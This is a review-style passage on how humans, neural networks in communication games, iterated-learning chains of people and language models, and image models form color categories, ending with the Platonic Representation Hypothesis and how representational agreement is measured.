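All 60 vocabularies were close to the optimal curve of the information bottleneck, and no further from it than human languages are. Their complexity ranged from 0.84 to 2.8 bits, almost the same as in the survey. Harder games led to somewhat more complex vocabularies. When there was no minimum distance between the two chips, no pair of networks reached 95%, yet their vocabularies were still efficient. Keeping only successful runs may have removed some inefficient vocabularies, but it therefore can't fully explain the efficiency of the rest.

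The vocabularies' low complexity is more surprising than their efficiency, since many random vocabularies are efficient too. It is possible to win more games with a more complex vocabulary. Chaabouni and colleagues used a standard clustering algorithm to divide the chips, which produced vocabularies that were good enough to win every game. In the hardest setting, the simplest of these had a complexity of 5.39 bits, while the most successful networks won 95% of their games with only 2.50 bits.

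To find the cause, the researchers let some speakers blend words during training, for example by sending 70% of one word and 30% of another. Blends can carry much more information than single words. A speaker that must choose between two words conveys at most 1 bit per message, but one that can mix them in steps of 10% has 11 possible messages and can convey up to log₂ 11, or about 3.5 bits.

The more blending the researchers allowed, the more complex the vocabularies became, even though the speakers had to use single words in the final test. With the most blending, the vocabularies were also less efficient. When the networks had to use single words throughout, larger speakers developed simpler vocabularies than smaller ones, so the simplicity did not come from a lack of computing power. Because the researchers directly varied how much blending was allowed, the experiment is good evidence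 that using separate words helps keep a vocabulary simple.

The categories themselves match less closely. They "depart to some extent" from human ones, according to the paper's supplement, as quoted by Carlsson and colleagues.

### Why a chain of learners reveals their biases

Every generation of people has to learn its language's words again. Researchers imitate this with iterated learning, in which each learner in a chain learns from the previous learner's output. The first learner sees some colors with their names and then names all the colors, including ones it has not seen. The second learner learns from a sample of those answers, and so on. Each learner fills the gaps in what it was shown according to its biases, and the small changes this introduces add up over many generations.

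Suppose that there are only two possible vocabularies, A and B, and that every learner begins by giving A a probability of 80%. The examples a learner sees point to its teacher's real vocabulary 75% of the time and to the other one 25% of the time. By Bayes' rule, a learner whose examples point to B should still give A a probability of

(0.8 × 0.25) / (0.8 × 0.25 + 0.2 × 0.75) = 0.57

A learner whose examples point to A should assign A a probability of 0.92. If each learner adopts a vocabulary with these probabilities and teaches it to the next, the vocabulary soon stops depending on the one the chain started with.

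| Generation | Chance of A if the chain began with A | Chance of A if the chain began with B |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 100% | 0% |
| 1 | 84% | 66% |
| 2 | 81% | 78% |
| 3 | 80% | 80% |

Both columns end at 80%, the probability that learners gave A before they saw any examples. *Cultural transmission results in convergence towards colour term universals* (Xu, Dowman and Griffiths, 2013) cites a 2007 proof that this holds in general if learners follow Bayes' rule, share the same starting expectations, and choose each vocabulary with the probability they assign to it. Real learners may not meet these conditions, so the end of a real chain is only a rough guide to their biases.

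The starting expectations include everything the learner brings to the task. For a person, that means their eyes, their brain and any language they already speak. A chain can therefore show that learners have a bias without showing where the bias came from.

### Chains of people

Xu and colleagues ran 30 chains of 13 people each at the University of California, Berkeley. Each person saw example colors labeled with two to six invented words, then labeled all 330 survey colors. There were six times as many examples as words. In 20 of the chains, the first person's examples came from a random vocabulary. The other ten chains began with the colors divided into equal bands by hue or by lightness.

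To compare two vocabularies C and C′, the researchers used a measure called variation of information:

VI = H(C) + H(C′) − 2 × I(C;C′)

H(C) is the uncertainty about which word in C applies to a randomly chosen chip, and I(C;C′) is how much the word in one vocabulary reveals about the word in the other. Two vocabularies that divide the chips identically have a VI of zero.

The random vocabularies quickly became regular. From the fourth generation on, they differed from the survey's languages no more than those languages differ from each other. Rotating the final vocabularies around the hue columns made the match worse, so the chains had grouped neighboring colors into categories and also put those categories roughly where the survey's languages put them.

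But everyone in the experiment spoke English, so they may have been using English categories under new names. To check this, Xu and colleagues asked nine other people to label the chips with "black", "white", "red", "green", "yellow" and "blue". The chains' final vocabularies were much less similar to these nine people's labelings than those labelings were to one another.

This check is weaker than it looks, because 16 of the 20 chains in the comparison had fewer than six words. Suppose the six English categories are equally common and a chain ends with three words, each covering exactly two of them. Every border in the new vocabulary is then an English border, yet the VI is log₂ 6 − log₂ 3 = 1 bit. So a chain could have reused English borders throughout and still have failed to match English. Xu and colleagues concede that they cannot fully separate general human biases from the effects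 of knowing English. A proper control would need speakers of many languages, which they say would be as big a challenge as the World Color Survey.

Imel, Culbertson and colleagues (2025), in *Iterated language learning is shaped by a drive for optimizing lossy compression*, found that the vocabularies in these chains also moved toward the optimal curve, although the participants never had to communicate. Because of the problem with English, they also analyzed chains in which people named Shepard circles, which vary in size and in the angle of a line inside them. English has no ready-made categories for these circles. Of 12 chains, eight ended up sorting the circles by angle, two sorted them by size, and two made no distinctions.

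The circle vocabularies also became more efficient. That result depends on how much weight the calculation gives to angle relative to size, and the researchers chose the weight that best fitted the same chains. But they kept it constant across generations, so the weight alone cannot explain the improvement over time. People therefore seem to form efficient categories even when they have none to copy. But we cannot tell from the circles whether people would put color categories in the same places if they did not know English.

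### Learning and communication in neural networks

Carlsson and colleagues tested learning across generations, as in the human chains, and communication, as in Chaabouni's networks, first separately and then together. Neither earlier setup had combined them. In the combined version, each generation began with a new speaker network learning from 300 examples of color names produced by the previous speaker. The new speaker then played a game in which a listener had to pick out the speaker's color from all 330 chips. The reward increased with the similarity between the chosen chip and the correct one, following the similarity formula from Regier, Kay and Khetarpal's 2007 model. After the game, the speaker named a new set of colors for the next generation to learn from. Carlsson and colleagues ran this process 100 times for each vocabulary size, for up to 250 generations each time.

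Learning alone tended to produce vocabularies simpler than human ones, and in about 6% of the runs, one word covered every color. Communication alone often produced vocabularies more complex than any in the survey. When the networks did both, all the vocabularies fell within the survey's range of complexity, even when the speaker had 100 words available.

The combination also led to more human-like categories. Carlsson and colleagues started about 300 runs from random vocabularies that were efficient but unlike any language in the survey. On average, the dissimilarity to the closest survey language fell from 0.38 to 0.25, where 0 means identical, and efficiency improved slightly. However, about 7% of the four-word vocabularies had no clear word for dark colors and combined categories in a way that the survey's languages do not.

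These results are in some tension with the earlier ones, in which communication alone kept Chaabouni's networks within roughly the human range. The difference may come from the games, since choosing between two well-separated chips takes less precision than finding one among 330. *A reinforcement-learning approach to efficient communication* (Kågebäck, Carlsson and colleagues, 2020) introduced the game with 330 choices and also varied the noise in the messages. According to Chaabouni and colleagues, the complexity of the resulting vocabularies depended on that noise. The number of color distinctions that networks make thus depends heavily on the experimenters' choices.

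Communication can lead networks away from human categories. In *Modeling Human-Like Color Naming Behavior in Context*, networks first learned from human color naming and then played communication games, and many of their categories ended up far from convex.

### Human vision in the inputs

The networks that started from scratch received no human color words, but CIELAB coordinates gave all of them information about human vision. In Chaabouni and colleagues' experiment, these coordinates were the networks' input, determined which pairs of chips could appear together, and were used to calculate efficiency. Carlsson and colleagues also based the reward on them. *Towards Human-Like Emergent Communication via Utility, Informativeness, and Complexity* describes another color game that uses CIELAB, with color frequencies and perceptual noise taken from the bottleneck model of human color naming.

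Chaabouni and colleagues conclude that efficient color naming does not depend on biological constraints specific to humans. This is reasonable for efficiency, since networks without human memory limits or laziness also achieved it. But the categories may still depend on human biology, because the experiments represented colors in CIELAB, a space modeled on human color perception.

Carlsson's networks also received some information about human vocabulary, because the researchers set how often each color came up using the need distribution that Zaslavsky and colleagues had inferred from the color words of real languages. This may have made the networks' categories more human-like. It cannot explain the differences between learning, communication and the combination of the two, because all three versions used the same frequencies. In Chaabouni's main experiment every color was equally common,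 so the color frequencies gave those networks no information about human vocabulary.

### Language models that name colors in English

Large language models are trained on a lot of human writing about color. In *Evolution and compression in LLMs*, Imel and Zaslavsky (2025) asked whether these models only imitate human color categories or also have their own bias toward efficient ones. An expanded version from March 2026 covers 39 models, from the early GPT-2 to Llama 3.3 70B and Gemini 2.0 Flash.

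In the first experiment, the researchers asked the model to name the color of each of the 330 chips in English, choosing from 14 words that included "peach", "lavender" and "maroon". They represented each chip by three numbers between 0 and 1, which were its red, green and blue values in sRGB, a standard code for colors on screens. A strong red, for example, was roughly [0.74, 0.13, 0.20].

Imel and Zaslavsky scored the answers for efficiency the same way Zaslavsky and colleagues had scored human languages. They also measured English alignment, which is how similarly the model and English speakers divide the chips. A score of 1 means the divisions are identical.

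No model matched English perfectly, but Gemini 2.0 Flash and the largest Gemma 3 model came close and were about as efficient as English. Llama 3.3 70B did less well despite its size, but well enough that the researchers included it in their second experiment. Many smaller models, and many not trained to follow instructions, produced no coherent categories.

The models may have had color categories despite these failures. Imel and Zaslavsky tested copies of Olmo 2 32B that its developers had saved at different points in training and released. Alignment with English rose only slightly during the first stage, which used up to 6 trillion pieces of text. It then jumped within the first 1,000 steps of a second stage, which included examples of following instructions. Perhaps the model already had much of the relevant knowledge but could not yet use it to answer the question.

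Some models produced color vocabularies closer to those of languages in the survey than to that of English. Olmo 2 32B's, for example, resembled that of Mayoruna, a language of the Amazon. Imel and Zaslavsky suggest that such models may have human-like color categories even though they fail at English color naming. That is possible, but the survey includes 110 languages, so a simple vocabulary is likely to resemble at least one of them.

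When the researchers replaced the sRGB values with CIELAB coordinates, even the best models named the colors badly. CIELAB represents human color similarity better than sRGB, so a system that worked from the distances between colors should have done at least as well with it. A likely reason for the poor results is that web pages often give a color's name next to its screen code but much less often next to its CIELAB coordinates. Giving the larger models a picture of the color instead of numbers did not improve their answers and sometimes made them worse.

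### Chains of language models with invented words

In the second experiment, Imel and Zaslavsky repeated the human chains with four models: Gemini 2.0 Flash, Gemma 3 27B, Qwen 2.5 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. The models learned in context, from examples in the prompt, with no change to their weights. The prompt listed sets of three numbers, with an invented word such as "Tovo" or "Feglu" after each set. It labeled the numbers "features" and did not mention color.

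The model then labeled all 330 chips, one at a time, and a random sample of its answers became the examples for the next generation. For vocabularies of two to six words, the chains started from the same random examples as the human chains. The researchers added a 14-word version, with 84 examples in the prompt. Each chain ran for up to 13 generations.

All four models' vocabularies became more efficient and more similar to the survey's languages, and they approached the optimal curve after about four generations, much as people's vocabularies had. Gemini's final vocabularies covered about the same range of complexity as human languages, and they were more efficient and closer to the survey's languages than those from the human chains. The other three models ended up with simple vocabularies at the low end of the human range.

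The evidence is much stronger for Gemini than for the others. Rotating Gemini's final categories around the hue columns clearly reduced their efficiency and their resemblance to the survey, but the same test was less conclusive for the other three. Imel and Zaslavsky also ran chains with a simple rule that gives each color the label of the most similar example in sRGB. With 14 words, Gemini scored better than this rule on every measure. The leading open models aligned less well with human languages than the rule did, even though the rule contains no information about color words.

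The outcome also depended on the prompt and the size of the model. The prompt included the model's ten most recent answers, and without them the chains more often collapsed into trivial vocabularies. Chains with smaller models collapsed even when the prompt included these answers. Of 20 chains with four small models, 19 ended with a single word for all colors and the other ended with two words.

Imel and Zaslavsky attribute Gemini's lead to its stronger ability to learn from examples in a prompt. If they are right, newer models should also produce the full human range of vocabularies. But the four models in the chains are now old, and the paper includes none of their successors.

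### Imitation or a bias toward efficiency

According to Imel and Zaslavsky, the chains show that the models are "not merely mimicking patterns in their training data". The invented words rule out the simplest kind of imitation, since no web page lists which colors are "Tovo". But a model could still reuse categories it learned from human text. It might treat [0.74, 0.13, 0.20] as red because it has seen similar codes next to the word "red". If most of the reddish examples in the prompt were labeled "Tovo", it could then give that label to everything it associates with red, and after a few generations "Tovo" would mean red.

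This would also explain why the chains came to resemble the survey's languages. A vocabulary that merges some English categories, for example by using one word for green and blue, looks like many of the vocabularies in the survey. Rotation cannot distinguish the two explanations, because reused human categories would also fit best in their human positions. Both explanations predict the observed drift, so it is only weak evidence for one over the other.

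Calling the numbers "features" may not have done much to hide that they were color codes. When Imel and Zaslavsky tried to run chains with Shepard circles, each described by one number for size and one for angle, Gemini had trouble. They suggest that text on the web often represents colors as numbers but probably never these circles, so the model could not connect the numbers to anything visible. If so, Gemini probably drew on what it had learned about color codes when it did well in the color chains.

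Gemini did better with pictures of the circles. Over the generations, it developed compact categories, which is some evidence of a general tendency to form them. But the researchers tested only one model with four words, and did not measure how efficient the categories were. Gemini's categories also depended on both size and angle, whereas the human chains had mostly settled on one or the other. This suggests that people and models can share a tendency to form compact categories without forming the same ones.

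Gomez-Villa and colleagues report that the choice of language model affects how vision-language models name colors, independently of how they process the image. They also found that these models could give the same color different names on different objects.

### Experiments that could tell the difference

One useful control would change the color codes but keep the distances between them, most simply by swapping the red and blue values. The strong red would then become [0.20, 0.13, 0.74], the code for a blue. A model that relies only on distances should still group the chips much as before, and its vocabulary should match the survey about as well. A model that recognizes the codes would instead put its borders where they belong for the colors the new codes normally represent, which would be the wrong places for the actual chips.

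Just shuffling the codes among the chips would not work. The model would see the same 330 codes, and their labels were random to begin with, so it would behave the same way.

*Representation in large language models* (2025) describes the closest existing experiment, which had a different purpose. In 2022, Patel and Pavlick gave a GPT model 60 color codes with their English names, then asked it to name colors from another part of the spectrum. In one version they rotated the color space, which gives the colors new codes but preserves the relations between them, as *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) explains. In both versions, the right name was among the model's top three answers 36% of the time.

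So a language model can use the relations between color codes without having memorized the codes. But Patel and Pavlick used real color names, and the model could have learned from text that orange lies between red and yellow. Their experiment does not show what a model would do with invented words and no human categories to guide it.

Another control would be to run the chains with CIELAB coordinates. The theory measures efficiency by distances in CIELAB, so a general bias toward compact categories should work at least as well there, but if the models depend on familiar color codes, the chains should do worse. Imel and Zaslavsky chose not to run this version because the models had named colors poorly from CIELAB coordinates. This gave the models the best chance of success, but it also meant using the codes they were most likely to recognize.

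A third possibility is to train a language model on text without color words and then run the same chains.

| Control | If the model reuses learned color categories | If it uses only the distances between the numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Swap red and blue values | Match with the survey gets worse | Match stays about the same |
| Use CIELAB coordinates | Match gets worse | Match stays the same or improves |
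| Remove color words from the training text | Match gets worse | Match stays about the same |

The first two controls take little effort, but a poor result could have more than one explanation. A model might have learned from text how similar colors look to people without learning where languages draw the borders between them. Swapping the red and blue values would disrupt that knowledge too. To isolate the effect of vocabulary, researchers could compare models trained on languages that divide the colors differently, such as a model trained only on a language that separates green from blue and another trained only on a language that does not.

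Imel and Zaslavsky report none of these controls for their chains and say the origin of the bias is unclear. It could come from the training data, training to follow instructions, or the size of the model.

Training without color words would be the most direct test but also the most difficult. Even with those words removed, descriptions of blood, grass and sky might still reveal much about color, just as Karkada and colleagues' model could recover the circle of months from other words. The model would also have to be large, since nearly all the small ones collapsed to a single word. *Emergent color categorization in a neural network trained for object recognition* reports an easier test, which looks for color categories in a network that learned to recognize objects in pictures, not to name colors.

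## Color in models trained only on text or only on images

A language model trained only on text learns without pictures, and an image model can learn without color words. Agreement between the two is therefore better evidence about the world than agreement between two language models, although people with similar eyes produced both the text and the pictures.

### Color similarity in text

Abdou, Kulmizev and colleagues (2021), in *Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?*, tested whether text alone contains information about which colors look alike. They used three early language models, BERT, RoBERTa and ELECTRA, and a survey in which 51 Americans had named the 330 chips. For each color word, they averaged the CIELAB positions of the chips people had given that name. Only 18 words were common enough to include.

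To find each word's representation in a model, the researchers put the word into 366 simple sentences, such as "the skirt is red", and averaged the resulting representations. They then calculated how similar every pair of words was in the model and in CIELAB, and compared the two sets of similarities using a rank correlation called Kendall's τ. The highest value for BERT in these sentences was 0.24. At that value, given two pairs of colors, the pair that is more similar in BERT is also more similar in CIELAB about 62% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. When the researchers shuffled the CIELAB positions among the words, the correlations were no longer significant. The match with human color space is therefore probably real, but it is far from exact.

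A second test by Abdou and colleagues gave more impressive figures, but it is weaker evidence than the first about what the models learned from text. They fitted a linear formula that predicted a chip's CIELAB coordinates from the models' representations, and it explained about three quarters of the variation beyond what a control explained. However, each chip's representation was an average over the words that the 51 people had used for it. If each word's representation were replaced with a random list of numbers, chips that most people called "red" would still have nearly identical lists, and the formula could still be fitted to predict where in CIELAB those chips lie. The control, which swapped the CIELAB positions of the chips, does not rule this out.

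Simple word statistics seem to contain much of the information. Word vectors from a simple network called FastText scored 0.23, almost the same as BERT. But larger versions of BERT scored higher than smaller ones, with 0.08 for the smallest, 0.16 for a medium-sized one and 0.24 for the largest.

Color words that often appear in fixed phrases, such as "Red Army" and "Black Death", matched CIELAB less well than others, presumably because these phrases reveal little about how the color looks. Warm colors matched better than cool ones. Abdou and colleagues connect this to Gibson and colleagues' finding that people communicate warm colors more precisely, which may affect what they write.

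People can learn color similarity from language too. Abdou and colleagues cite research showing that people blind from birth have a good understanding of which colors are alike. They cannot have learned this by looking, so they must have learned much of it from what sighted people say.

### Counting which colors occur together

Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, looked for the same arrangement in pictures, as an illustration of their claim that capable networks converge on one model of reality. Their method relies on pointwise mutual information (PMI), which measures how much more often two things occur together than they would by chance:

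PMI(a, b) = log₂ [P(a, b) / (P(a) × P(b))]

Here P(a, b) is how often a and b occur together, and P(a) and P(b) are how often each occurs overall. Suppose we take 1,000 pairs of neighboring pixels from photographs. The first pixel is red in 100 pairs, while the second is orange in 50 and blue in 400.

| Second pixel | Pairs with red expected by chance | Pairs with red observed | PMI |
|---|---|---|---|
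| Orange | 5 | 20 | 2 |
| Blue | 40 | 20 | −1 |

Red occurs next to orange 20 times and next to blue 20 times. Orange is rare in these photographs, so 20 is four times the number expected for red and orange, but it is half the number expected for red and blue. By PMI, red and orange are therefore closely related, and red and blue are unrelated.

Huh and colleagues calculated PMI from 300,000 pairs of pixels, at most four pixels apart, in a standard collection of small photographs. They sorted the colors into a grid of RGB values and treated each cell as a label, so the calculation used information about which colors occurred near each other but not about which were similar. They then placed the colors in three dimensions so that pairs with high PMI were close together. When they rotated, scaled and flipped this arrangement to fit CIELAB, the two looked much alike.

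They compared it with the arrangement of 20 color words in RoBERTa and in SimCSE, a model built on RoBERTa that learns to represent whole sentences. These arrangements looked similar too. However, the picture side of the comparison uses only counts, with no trained network. The paper also shows the arrangements side by side without scoring how well they match, so readers have to judge by eye, as Berlin and Kay did in 1969.

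The result for pictures arises because neighboring pixels usually belong to the same surface, whose color changes gradually with light and shade, so similar colors tend to be neighbors. The method should recover the order of almost any quantity that varies smoothly across a picture, including infrared brightness. The continuity of surfaces is a fact about the world that any learner with a camera could pick up. But the arrangement has three dimensions resembling those of CIELAB partly because the camera recorded red, green and blue.

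Models trained only on text must learn their arrangement of colors in another way, for example from people using "red" and "orange" for similar things, such as fires and sunsets. The two processes are very different, so their similar results are some evidence for a common cause, which could be how materials reflect light, how human eyes respond to it, or both.

### Comparing languages with each other and with perception

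If language models learned the structure of color as people see it, their representations should match CIELAB well in every language. Loyola and colleagues tested this with six models. Five (two versions of Gemma, plus Llama, Mistral and Qwen) learned only from text, and the sixth, PaliGemma, also learned from pictures. The researchers used one dataset of plain color descriptions, such as "dark green", in ten languages, and another of more fanciful names, such as "garden's darkest night", in six.

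They used centered kernel alignment (CKA) to measure how well the pattern of similarities in one representation matches the pattern in another, with 1 being a perfect match. Scores ranged from about 0 to 0.2 between a model's representations of the descriptions and the CIELAB positions of the colors, and from about 0.15 to 0.7 between the model's representations of the same colors described in two languages.

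Because CKA works like a correlation, we can estimate how much of the agreement between languages could come from perception. If the patterns for English and Korean each matched CIELAB at 0.2 and had nothing else in common, they would match each other at only 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04. CIELAB is an imperfect measure of perception, so the true figure could be somewhat higher, but most of the agreement between languages must have another source. Without the CIELAB scores, someone might conclude from that agreement that the models had found the structure of color itself.

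Loyola and colleagues conclude that the models learned how languages talk about color more than how colors look. The scores fit that conclusion, but the results for different languages are not independent. Thompson and colleagues had trained a separate network for each language, while here a single model processed all of them, so every comparison relies on the same weights. Many languages also share pieces of words. For example, the Portuguese descriptions include "navy", and the Swedish ones include *turkås*, for turquoise. Descriptions such as "light blue" and "light green" may also be similar in every language simply because both contain the word for "light".

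The way agreement between languages changes inside the models supports this suspicion. A network computes its representations in successive stages, called layers. Agreement was highest at the start (0.56 to 0.71 on average, depending on the model), before the models had processed the words in context, and fell to between 0.29 and 0.56 by the last layer. Loyola and colleagues themselves attribute the early agreement partly to shared pieces of words.

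The match with CIELAB also peaked early, within the first seven layers, and then dropped by about 80% toward the output. The last layers prepare the model's prediction of the next word, which may depend little on how similar two colors look. A study that examines only the last layer could therefore miss a match in earlier layers.

The scores were higher for a set of 122 Munsell chips, and they fell less in the later layers. Much of the difference in scores comes from sample size, because small samples tend to give higher CKA scores. When Loyola and colleagues cut the English descriptions to 122, the peak scores were between 0.20 and 0.26, which closed most of the gap. The same bias may have raised the scores between languages, since seven of the ten have fewer than 350 descriptions, but it is unlikely to explain scores as high as 0.7.

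Common color words account for most of the match with perception. The peak score was between 0.31 and 0.41 for English descriptions that contained a basic color term, such as "bright red", but at most 0.10 for those without one, such as "dull teal". A model with a low score can still have information about color. A simple classifier could use one layer of Mistral to sort descriptions into warm and cool colors with 96.7% accuracy, although detecting a word such as "green" would have been enough for many of them.

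*Geometry of Human Perceptual Domains Emerges Transiently in LLM Representations* (Singh and Chopra, 2026) found a similar rise and fall across layers in four models. In Llama, colors formed a clear wheel in the early-middle layers, which broke up in later layers. But Singh and Chopra gave the models codes, such as #9B081A for a dark red, instead of color words. Each code gives the amounts of red, green and blue as three pairs of characters. A model could get a rough color wheel by reading the three pairs as numbers, without learning anything about how people see or describe colors.

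### Color categories in image models

Image models can show whether color categories need language. In *Emergent color categorization in a neural network trained for object recognition* (2022), de Vries, Akbarinia and colleagues studied a network trained to sort photographs from ImageNet, a large hand-labeled collection, into 1,000 kinds of objects. Its training did not include naming colors.

The researchers adapted the classic experiment with pigeons. They replaced the network's last layer with a new one and trained only that layer, using pictures of a word printed in a hue from one of several narrow ranges. Then they tested which of these ranges the network matched every other hue to. If the network represented hue as a smooth continuum, the borders between hues matched to different ranges should fall halfway between the training hues and move with them, whereas if it had categories, the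 borders should stay in the same place.

Across 900 versions of this test, with four to nine training ranges in different positions, the borders mostly stayed in place and divided the hues into about seven regions. The pattern was closer to that of a simulated network with fixed categories (74% overlap) than to that of one with moving borders (48%). Ten people who did a similar matching task on a tablet had borders in roughly the same places, with a broad green region and narrower ones between red and yellow. As with the pigeons, an uneven color space might also explain this, since borders would tend to fall where the representation changes fastest.

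As a control, the researchers trained the same kind of network on the same pictures, but only to tell natural scenes from man-made ones. Its color borders were much less like human ones. Randomly shifting the hues of each training picture also destroyed the pattern. Most other architectures gave similar results to the original, though VGG-19 did not. The task and the colors in the pictures therefore both matter, and the exact architecture seems to matter less.

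In *Exploring the categorical nature of colour perception*, Akbarinia (2025) followed this with a test of 28 networks, training a small classifier on top of each to pick the odd one out of four images. Two images showed the color of one chip, and the other two each showed a typical example of a different category, such as red or orange. If the classifier picked red as the odd one out, the chip counted as closer to orange. Akbarinia repeated this for every pair among eight categories to assign each chip a single category, then compared the results with the names people had given 209 of the chips.

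| Network or rule | Chips in the same category as for people |
|---|---|
| Nearest typical color in RGB, with no network | 68% |
| Networks trained to recognize objects | Up to 76% |
| CLIP, image layers only | Up to 89% |
| CLIP, choosing among color words | Up to 95% |
| 24 networks trained on different visual tasks | 16% to 82% |

CLIP learned to match pictures with their captions, so its training included many color words. Its lead over the object networks suggests that language brings categories closer to human ones, even when the test involves only the image layers. But CLIP and the object networks also trained on different pictures, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of language.

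The rule in the first row, which only measures distances between RGB values, gets 68%, the same as one of the two object networks. Much of the match in the other rows could therefore come from the way cameras encode color. Akbarinia replies that when only confident answers counted, the rule's accuracy fell to about a third, while the networks' accuracy hardly changed.

The last row is the most informative because its 24 networks had the same architecture, learned from the same four million pictures, and differed only in their task. Networks trained to recognize objects or classify scenes had fairly human-like color categories, and those trained on tasks involving depth had moderately human-like ones. Networks trained on tasks such as detecting edges in a flat image scored near the 12.5% expected by chance. The pictures and architecture are therefore not enough to give a network human-like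 color categories, and training for some tasks seems to destroy the rough match that RGB values provide.

This also revises the earlier conclusion that object recognition is the deciding factor. The network that sorted natural from man-made scenes may have done badly because its task was too simple to require much information about color, rather than because it was trained on scenes instead of objects.

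*Alignment and Refinement* (Gokan and Shapiro, 2026) compared 21 networks, some trained only on images and others on images and language. It reports that language strengthened weak color categories that the image-only networks also had, rather than creating new ones. It also reports that language aligned the networks' categories with each other early in training. Garside and colleagues proposed that language plays a similar role in people by settling where the borders between color categories go.

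### Broad groups and finer structure

Human color categories have soft edges, so a color can be partly red and partly brown. In *Beyond Color Geometry*, Igali and Shamoi (2026) tested whether image models reproduce this. Their reference was a color-naming model that builds on a survey of 2,496 people and gives each color a degree of membership in 86 overlapping categories. They showed the 330 chips to eleven image models, as flat patches and as shaded spheres.

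They first grouped the chips by their similarity in each model and compared the groups with the human categories. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match, all eleven models scored between 0.27 and 0.36, and the margins of error overlapped.

The models differed much more when Igali and Shamoi compared the full pattern of similarities, including partial memberships. Two masked autoencoders, which learn by filling in hidden parts of pictures, correlated most strongly with the human pattern, at 0.67. The other models ranged from 0.44 to 0.58.

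Some of this correlation might only reflect distances between colors, since colors with similar names also tend to be close in CIELAB. Igali and Shamoi therefore calculated a partial correlation, which removes what CIELAB explains:

partial correlation = (r_mh − r_mc × r_hc) / √[(1 − r_mc²)(1 − r_hc²)]

Here m, h and c stand for the model, the human categories and CIELAB, so r_mh is the correlation between the model and the human categories. If all three correlations were 0.6, the partial correlation would be (0.6 − 0.36) / 0.64, or about 0.38. For the shaded spheres, the partial correlation was as high as 0.47 for the masked autoencoders and at most 0.28 for the other models. It was close to zero for one version of CLIP.

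A network trained to reconstruct a picture needs the exact shade of every part, while one trained to name the main object can ignore small differences. In photographs, the masked autoencoders also retained the background's color about as well as the main object's, whereas models trained with captions retained the object's color better than the background's. This makes the training objective a plausible cause of the finer differences. But the eleven models also differed in their training pictures, size and other details, so Igali and Shamoi describe the result as an association.

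These studies suggest that, roughly, image models trained for many different purposes share broad color groups, while the finer structure within and between the groups depends more on the training method. The evidence is not conclusive. Equal scores do not prove that the eleven models have the same groups, because two models can each match the human categories moderately well in different ways. Akbarinia's results also partly conflict with this pattern. Networks trained on different tasks often put the same chip in different categories, although their underlying preferences among the categories were fairly similar (a correlation of about 0.65 for most tasks). The networks for flat-image tasks did not share even the broad human groups.

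Researchers also haven't settled which training method produces the most human-like fine structure. *Do Vision Encoders Exhibit Human-like Color Thresholds?* (Ehab, Hernández-Cámara and colleagues, 2026) cites a study by Wickramanayaka and Oizumi that compared 16 networks with people's similarity judgments for 93 colors. Only versions of CLIP matched the human pattern in detail. Studies may disagree because they compare models with different human data, and judging how similar two colors look is a different task from naming them. Either way, we can't rank models on "human-like" color structure as if it were a single property.

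Ehab and colleagues examined an even finer level, the smallest differences that people can detect. For each of 18 colors, they chose 250 shades that people cannot distinguish from it and 250 that people can. They then took the 250 shades closest to the color in each of 50 models and compared them with the 250 that people cannot distinguish. The score is the number of shades in both sets divided by the number in either, and the best model reached 0.22.

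Ehab and colleagues interpret this as weak agreement with human vision, but all the models did worse than chance. Choosing 250 of the 500 shades at random would put about 125 in both sets and 375 in at least one, for a score of 0.33. Scores below that are hard to explain if the measure works as described. Until someone explains them, the study is poor evidence about how well the models match human thresholds.

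### What image models share with people

An image model that has never processed a color word has still learned from people in other ways, most obviously through labels. ImageNet's categories include lemons and oranges, and separating yellow from orange can help a network tell them apart. People chose those categories, and they may have named the two fruits separately partly because the fruits look different to human eyes. Masked autoencoders avoid this problem because they need no labels.

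Models trained only on images may still learn the biases of the people who took the pictures. *The "super-importance of hue" in psychophysics, physiology, and AI* reports that the objects in several image collections are mostly orangish. Networks trained on such pictures had a pattern of color thresholds similar to that of humans. The bias could come from the world, if objects really are warmer in color than their surroundings, or from photographers who prefer warm-colored subjects. The same question arose about the photographs that Gibson and colleagues used.

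The mix of colors in an image collection can affect where the borders between color categories fall. When de Vries and colleagues sorted the hues in ImageNet into seven clusters without using a network, many of the borders were close to those in the trained network. If photographers had chosen other subjects, some of those borders might have moved. Akbarinia suggests testing the influence of the training pictures by changing their colors systematically.

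Human influence can also reach a network through images of manufactured things. People choose the colors of paint, clothes and toys, and they may favor colors that are easy to name. Akbarinia's 24 networks learned mostly from indoor scenes, where such things are common.

The tests can also make models look more human. Akbarinia's method assigned every chip to one of eight human categories, so it could not have revealed a category that people lack. The method of de Vries and colleagues is better in this respect because it let borders appear anywhere in the hue range.

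## The Platonic Representation Hypothesis and how agreement is measured

Huh and colleagues used color as one example of a much broader claim, the Platonic Representation Hypothesis. It holds that neural networks with different data, objectives and architectures are converging on "a shared statistical model of reality" as they become more capable. The name comes from Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners see only the shadows of objects. Pictures and text correspond to the shadows, and the hypothesis is that good enough networks recover the world that produced both.

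The hypothesis makes two claims. The first is that capable networks end up alike, which a 2021 paper on vision models had called the "Anna Karenina scenario", after Tolstoy's line that all happy families are alike. The second is that they are alike because they reflect the world. Evidence for the first claim is not enough to establish the second.

### The evidence from 2024

Huh and colleagues measured agreement with neighborhood overlap (mKNN). For each item, they found the k nearest neighbors in each of two models and counted how many appeared on both lists:

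overlap = (1/n) × Σ (all items i) |N_A(i) ∩ N_B(i)| / k

Here n is the number of items, and N_A(i) and N_B(i) are the nearest neighbors of item i in models A and B. If three of a photograph's ten neighbors are the same in both models, the photograph scores 0.3.

"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" first compared 78 vision models, grouped by how many tasks from a standard benchmark each could solve. The more tasks the models in a group could solve, the more their representations of photographs of places agreed. The models differed in architecture, objective and training pictures, but nobody had varied these one at a time. Developers may also have trained the strong models in similar ways.

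Huh and colleagues compared vision models with language models using captioned pictures from Wikipedia. They gave the pictures to the vision model and the captions to the language model. A lighthouse, for example, scored 1 if the ten pictures nearest to its picture in the vision model's representations matched the ten captions nearest to its caption in the language model's. Language models that predicted text better overlapped more with vision models. Language models that overlapped more with DINOv2, a vision model from Meta that learns from pictures alone, also did better on tests of common sense and mathematics.

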